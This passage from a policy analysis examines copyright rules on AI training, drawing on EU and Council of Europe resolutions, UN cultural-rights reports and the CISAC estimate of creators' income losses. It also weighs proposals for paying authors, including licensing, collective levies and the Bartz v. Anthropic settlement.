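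Szpunar had to consider the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to certain special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. He thinks training can pass all three steps. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that no exception could cover every kind of training, because a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients differs from a service whose songs compete with human ones. That distinction fits the test's wording better than a single answer for all training.

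The publisher may still win. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports Szpunar's view that Gemini's use of articles in its answers may infringe publishers' rights. But Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. The opinion is not binding and the judges have yet to rule, so the EU question remains open.

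### What lawmakers have done

In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative system on the EU market, wherever the company trained it, and for fair payment for the use of protected works. Members passed it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU calls for fair pay for creators* (2026). The resolution also cites article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the forerunner of the right Xanthaki invokes.

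The resolution is not binding, and it does not clearly choose an opt-in. The version the Parliament's legal committee approved in January asked the Commission to explore tools to prevent the use of works, which suggests that owners would still have to act. An earlier draft had proposed a central EU register of opt-outs. Jensen reports that the Society of Audiovisual Authors considered this a waste of time and money, because opt-outs do not lead to licences or payment. By contrast, Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) quotes technology industry warnings that stricter safeguards could burden European innovators and make them less competitive.

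The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, went further. Its Parliamentary Assembly adopted Jensen's proposals almost unchanged on 23 April. In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026), the Assembly asks states to make clear that the mining exceptions do not apply to AI training. Developers would then need permission unless some other exception applied, which is close to an opt-in. The Assembly also wants disclosure of training data, and a presumption that a commercial system used protected works if its provider is not transparent.

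This resolution is not binding either, and it is stricter than Xanthaki's position in one way, because the Assembly makes no exception for research. A university training a model on medical papers could therefore need permission from every publisher. Jensen's own report mentions Council of Europe guidelines that recommend exceptions for education and research. It also records a warning from the committee's hearings with experts that clearing the rights to billions of items is virtually impossible. Others at the hearings thought licensing could work.

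The British government had favoured an opt-out exception similar to article 4. It abandoned the plan in a March 2026 report, after receiving 11,520 consultation responses, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*. That was a victory for creators, but it did not create a system for asking their permission.

### Why exceptions can also protect cultural rights

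Exceptions save companies money, but they also let libraries preserve books, researchers search millions of texts, and artists reuse earlier works. These uses all serve the rights to culture and science that article 15 sets alongside authors' interests.

Xanthaki made much of this case in *Digitalization of cultural heritage* (2025), a report to the Human Rights Council dated five months before the one on AI. She describes exceptions there as a common way to protect creators without needlessly limiting public access. She writes that copyright rules can violate cultural rights, and that this is "very evident and well documented". She wants governments to favour open access to digitised heritage and to ensure that plain copies of public domain works do not create new rights. She also recommends General Comment No. 17 for guidance on finding the right balance.

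Farida Shaheed, the first holder of the mandate, favoured broader copyright exceptions in a 2015 report (A/HRC/28/57). In her heritage report, Xanthaki cites Shaheed's view that the human right of authors requires more protection than most countries' copyright laws on some points and less on others. She also draws on Shaheed in saying that the three-step test should consider what heritage means to communities as well as owners' economic interests. In the AI report, Xanthaki asks for more protection and says almost nothing about where there should be less.

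The two reports do not contradict each other outright. Even in the heritage report, Xanthaki wants communities to decide whether AI developers may use datasets of their heritage. But she also says open access might include commercial reuse, and AI companies would want to download open museum archives. She criticises copyright for "locking up" orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. An opt-in rule would also keep these works out of training, since nobody could give permission.

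Copyright may also be the wrong tool for protecting authors. An opt-in under copyright law gives the decision to the rights holder, who may be a record label rather than the songwriter. Xanthaki observes in the heritage report that market actors are much more likely than communities to use intellectual property to restrict access. If she dislikes big companies fighting over individuals' work, she should worry about a rule that lets some of those companies decide who can use it. To serve the human right, the law would have to require authors' own agreement even after they have sold the copyright.

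### An opt-in for commercial training only

A compromise would require permission for commercial training but not for research. This fits Xanthaki's position in both reports, since she raises no objection to article 3 and accepts that the three-step test can allow non-commercial cultural uses. It would also accommodate the public's right to benefit from science.

The Hamburg ruling shows how companies could get around a requirement to obtain permission for commercial training. If a research body can lawfully build a dataset without permission and then publish it, a company can train on it. To prevent this, the law would need to attach the restriction to the dataset, so that anyone who later used it for a commercial model had to obtain permission. That would require records of what each dataset contains and who made it, which is another reason to put transparency first.

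Whether a use is commercial may also be the wrong test. IPKat's diagnostic tool for doctors could well be a commercial product, yet it takes no work away from the people who wrote the medical texts it was trained on. A free song generator could do musicians more harm. The American cases suggest asking instead whether the system competes with the works it was trained on, which was decisive in Ross and might have changed the result in Kadrey. That test would follow the harm more closely, but it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can both help doctors and write songs, because its developer has to know before training whether it needs permission.

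## Artists' income and who would be paid

Paragraphs 47 to 52 of the report, on artists' incomes, are mostly about competition between AI and human work. Xanthaki accepts that AI creates some new jobs, such as algorithmic curator, but describes how artists lose work and income. Platforms invest in cheap AI-generated material and promote it so that they pay less in copyright. Clients commission less illustration, photography, writing, editing and translation, and when they do hire someone, it is often just to check AI output. Performers give up their voice or image for a single payment. Artists then have less reason to make new work, and may stop sharing it in case someone uses it without their consent.

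Only part of this chain depends on whose works a company used for training. If a company trained a music generator entirely on licensed recordings, a composer of background tracks for shops could lose just as many commissions to it as to one trained on unlicensed recordings. A training fee might compensate her if her recordings were among those licensed, but it would not bring back her customers. The people whose works are in a dataset only partly overlap with the people who lose work to the model, so a scheme designed to pay one group will miss some of the other.

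The evidence for the chain is uneven. Xanthaki writes that "reports suggest" the fall in demand and the shift to checking machine output, and cites one submission. Her source for the claim that platforms promote their own AI material is a Swiss broadcaster's news story. She also cites a survey in which 73 per cent of British creative workers believed that AI was changing the quality of work in their industries, a finding about opinion rather than pay.

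### Where the 24 per cent comes from

Xanthaki's main figure is that creators could lose "nearly a quarter of their income" within a few years. It comes from the *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024), which the consulting firm PMP Strategy produced for CISAC, the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for authors.

For music, the consultants took the royalties that CISAC's members collect, divided them by source, and projected each stream to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. They then estimated that AI music would replace 30 per cent of digital royalties, 22 per cent of those from television and radio, 22 per cent of those from live and background music, and 21 per cent of those from CDs and video. These rates give a loss of about €4 billion in 2028, or 24 per cent of a projected total of about €16 billion. The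 estimated loss over the five years to 2028 is €10 billion.

The replacement rates are informed guesses. PMP Strategy interviewed about fifty people, including some from technology companies, and held workshops with CISAC's members. It says it built and validated its assumptions with the collecting societies and CISAC's team, who know the business well but also had an interest in a high estimate. The firm says it does not guarantee its conclusions.

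The 24 per cent is also a shortfall from the income projected for 2028 without AI, not a fall from today's level. The study's chart starts at about €10 billion in 2023. Taking 24 per cent off the projected €16 billion leaves about €12 billion, so music creators would still collect roughly a fifth more in 2028 than in 2023, though inflation would presumably absorb much of that.

Xanthaki quotes the study's sentence about music accurately, but she introduces it without mentioning music and writes "income" instead of royalties. A songwriter may also live on concert fees, commissions or teaching, which the music estimate does not count. The study does not cover novelists or illustrators. Xanthaki also says the study "highlighted" the "potential cannibalisation of creators' revenue streams", but on the page she cites, that phrase describes one of the questions the consultants set out to answer.

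UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, used the same figure in February 2026 in *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, along with a projected loss of 21 per cent for audiovisual creators. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* said music creators' revenues could "fall by 24 per cent", which leaves out the comparison with a future without AI. Net Influencer's *AI threatens to erase billions in creator revenue as digital income surges* attributes both figures to CISAC and PMP Strategy, and both appear in CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), so UNESCO's numbers are not independent support for Xanthaki's. The audiovisual estimate counts more kinds of income, including authors' shares of production budgets and of spending on dubbing and subtitling.

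*Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (Karim, 2026), a news story about the UNESCO report, quotes Xanthaki urging states, international organisations and artists to stop AI from restricting the rights of people who want to do creative work. By these people she meant "not only artists, but anyone who wants to take part in artistic life". This matches the emphasis of her own report but gives little support to the claim about pay, since someone who writes songs for pleasure has no royalties to lose.

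### What collecting societies have earned since

So far, collecting societies are collecting more money. CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) puts royalties across all the arts at a record €13.97 billion for 2024, up 6.6 per cent. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, gives about €15.5 billion for 2025, up another 11.3 per cent. But about 52 per cent of the 2025 increase came from The MLC, a new American member whose collections CISAC counted for the first time. Without it, growth would have been a little over 5 per cent. Royalties from television and radio fell by about 3 per cent.

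Record companies are growing as well. Music revenues rose 6.4 per cent in 2025, to $31.7 billion, according to AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026).

None of this refutes the 2024 study, which projected the largest losses in the later years. Its music figures imply growth of about 10 per cent a year without AI and about 4 per cent with it. Excluding The MLC, actual growth in 2024 and 2025 was between the two. AI may already be costing songwriters money, or the forecast without AI may have been too optimistic. The comparison is rough because the chart's starting point of €10 billion is lower than CISAC's published collections suggest.

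The totals are also a poor guide to individual authors' income. Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports* describes the music portion as royalties to "songwriters and publishers", so some of it is company revenue. A society can also pay authors more in a year when it collects less. SACD, a French authors' society, did so in 2025, according to Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026), which attributes the lower collections to a decline in audiovisual income.

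### Demand for illustrators, translators and writers

Illustrators and translators often live on commissions, which collecting societies don't handle. For them, the data are closer to Xanthaki's account. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, published in a management journal in 2025, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job posts on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17 per cent.

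These losses of work occurred with tools much weaker than today's. But the researchers also found that the automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. That does not fit well with Xanthaki's claim that clients often hire creative workers merely to review machine output, though the claim could be true of translation, which the study does not single out. In a January 2024 survey of members of the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, about a third of the translators who replied and a quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

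Surveys of the public are even weaker evidence. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 69 per cent of 9,000 people in eight countries said that fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, but most of them presumably do not know what musicians earn.

### Selling a voice once

Xanthaki reports in paragraph 51 that some artists do give permission, signing contracts for their voice or image on a buyout basis, which means that one payment covers all later uses. She quotes the performers' union Equity, which objects that the recordings "may be used forever and on thousands of different projects". A voice actor might accept a day's fee for a recording session and then compete for work with a copy of her voice for the rest of her career.

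An opt-in rule would not help an artist who has already opted in. The human right does not in itself forbid buyouts, since a one-time payment can be enough. A government applying the UN Committee's test of an adequate standard of living would have to compare the fee with what the company may do in return.

Xanthaki recommends that governments prevent "non-consensual" use of artists' biometric data and regulate synthetic replicas. Only the second measure could help the actor who signed, since she consented. For example, a law could limit how long a company may use her replica before it must pay her again. The 24 per cent figure also excludes her losses, because PMP Strategy left voice cloning out of its music estimate, considering it mainly a matter of performers' rights.

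### What Xanthaki would do about pay

In paragraph 24, Xanthaki suggests a "collective compensation fund", financed by a tax on what large AI platforms earn. She gives no rate and does not say who would qualify. She presents the fund and harmonised European standards as two options, which is odd because a technical standard would not pay anyone. The fund does not appear in her final recommendations, so a government could follow all of them without creating it.

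The CISAC study projects that AI services in music and audiovisual will earn €9 billion in 2028, while creators in the two fields lose about €8.5 billion. A 10 per cent tax on those services would raise €900 million for such a fund, roughly a tenth of the loss. CISAC says it represents more than five million creators. If they shared the money equally, each would receive less than €180 for the year, before administrative costs. A tax on everything a general-purpose AI company earns would raise far more, but the company could reasonably ask why musicians should have a claim on its income from software tools.

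Xanthaki adds in paragraph 66 that benefit-sharing "can help" compensate communities and creators. This could suit a people with a recognised council that can negotiate and distribute the proceeds among its members. It is harder to see how it would work for thousands of illustrators who have never met and whose drawings are in the same dataset. She raises the idea in a paragraph on human rights impact assessments and does not explain it further.

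Her recommendations offer two routes to payment. In paragraph 69(f), she asks governments to strengthen the legal protection of rights holders' interests, which would not necessarily bring authors any money. In paragraph 70(c), she addresses authors' pay more directly, asking everyone involved in AI to develop licensing that protects human authors and ensures "equitable remuneration and meaningful control". In copyright law, equitable remuneration often means a right to be paid for a use that one cannot refuse, so by adding control she presumably means something more. But licences are normally granted by the rights holder, who may not be the author.

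### Where licence money goes

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examines who would be paid in *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, a paper she posted in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, quotes her warning that lawmakers may invoke human rights to justify payment and still leave creators "with little or nothing". She thinks it only fair that creators share in the value AI companies derive from their work, but she objects that publishers, labels and studios often hold the copyright, so strengthening it may benefit them without improving authors' pay.

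Izyumenko mainly criticises the European Parliament's resolution of March 2026, which describes widespread copyright violations by AI companies as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. The same objection applies to paragraph 69(f) of Xanthaki's report. Izyumenko too relies on article 15(1)(c), and she asks what any payment scheme does for creators beyond securing revenue for intermediaries.

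The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, a case over pirated books, shows what an author might receive. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees and costs. For trade and university press books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, so a novelist with one eligible book would receive about $1,550 before deductions. If fees and costs took a fifth of the fund, that would fall to about $1,240.

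The payment is welcome to many novelists, but it does not replace an income. It compensates them for piracy and not for training, which the judge had ruled to be fair use. Only works registered in time with the US Copyright Office were eligible, which excluded many foreign authors. A writer who had sold her copyright outright, with no continuing royalties, would generally have had no claim, even though she was still the author for the purposes of article 15.

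### Paying authors directly

Geiger proposes replacing the EU's opt-out for commercial training with a statutory scheme that would require payment to authors. According to the copyright policy site Infojustice, he wants the money to go directly to authors, and points to existing European schemes that have raised significant sums. Some of those schemes split the proceeds equally between authors and producers, which would give an author the same half share as in the Bartz settlement.

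Under a licence, a publisher could negotiate the author's share away. The right Geiger proposes would prevent this, but only if authors cannot transfer it. Otherwise a label could ask for it in its standard contract, and a young musician would probably sign. Geiger's scheme would meet Xanthaki's demand for fair pay but not her demand for meaningful control, because it would give authors no general veto.

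Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, objects to any charge for training. In *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration*, he argues that making upfront payment a condition of lawful training is likely to impede innovation. He prefers a levy on the supply and use of AI systems that can substitute for human work, with the proceeds supporting creators. A company would pay once it had a product that competed with creators' work, and could not avoid the levy by training the model in a country with looser rules.

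An output levy matches the economic harm more closely than a training fee does. It would apply to the maker of the fully licensed music generator, whose product still takes commissions from the background composer. But it is not tied to particular works, so someone has to decide which creators deserve support. A committee could spend the money on festivals and grants, and an illustrator whose style was out of fashion might never receive any of it. That might be good cultural policy, but it would be hard to describe as protecting the interests that result from her own drawings.

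Izyumenko likewise finds weaknesses in a general AI tax for culture and in a legal right to a small payment for each creator. Under such a right, paying every author whose work is in a dataset of billions of items could mean sums too small to justify the cost of sending them. Limiting payment to those who can prove a substantial loss would exclude people who can't afford lawyers.

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed something like the latter. Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, explains that Gans would let companies train without permission and let creators recover lost profits above a threshold. A novelist would have to show what she would have earned if the AI had never existed. Brinsa objects that she would need to pay an expert for this, possibly after losing the income she would have used to pay them. The CISAC study shows how uncertain such a calculation is even for a whole industry.

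Collective payment avoids these individual claims. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licensing happens mainly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders and cannot cover most of the content used for training. It proposes a collective scheme tied to model training, after the French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy. Mistral's support for a levy counts against Xanthaki's suggestion that AI companies simply don't want to pay, though a levy may also appeal to a company because it removes the risk of being sued.

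Any collective scheme needs organisations that can find authors and pay them. Net Influencer, citing the UNESCO study, reports that collecting societies for music exist in just over two thirds of the reporting countries, but fewer than a quarter of developing countries have one for literature, visual arts or photography. A songwriter in Germany could receive her share through GEMA, while an illustrator in a country with no society for visual artists would first need an organisation to collect her share.
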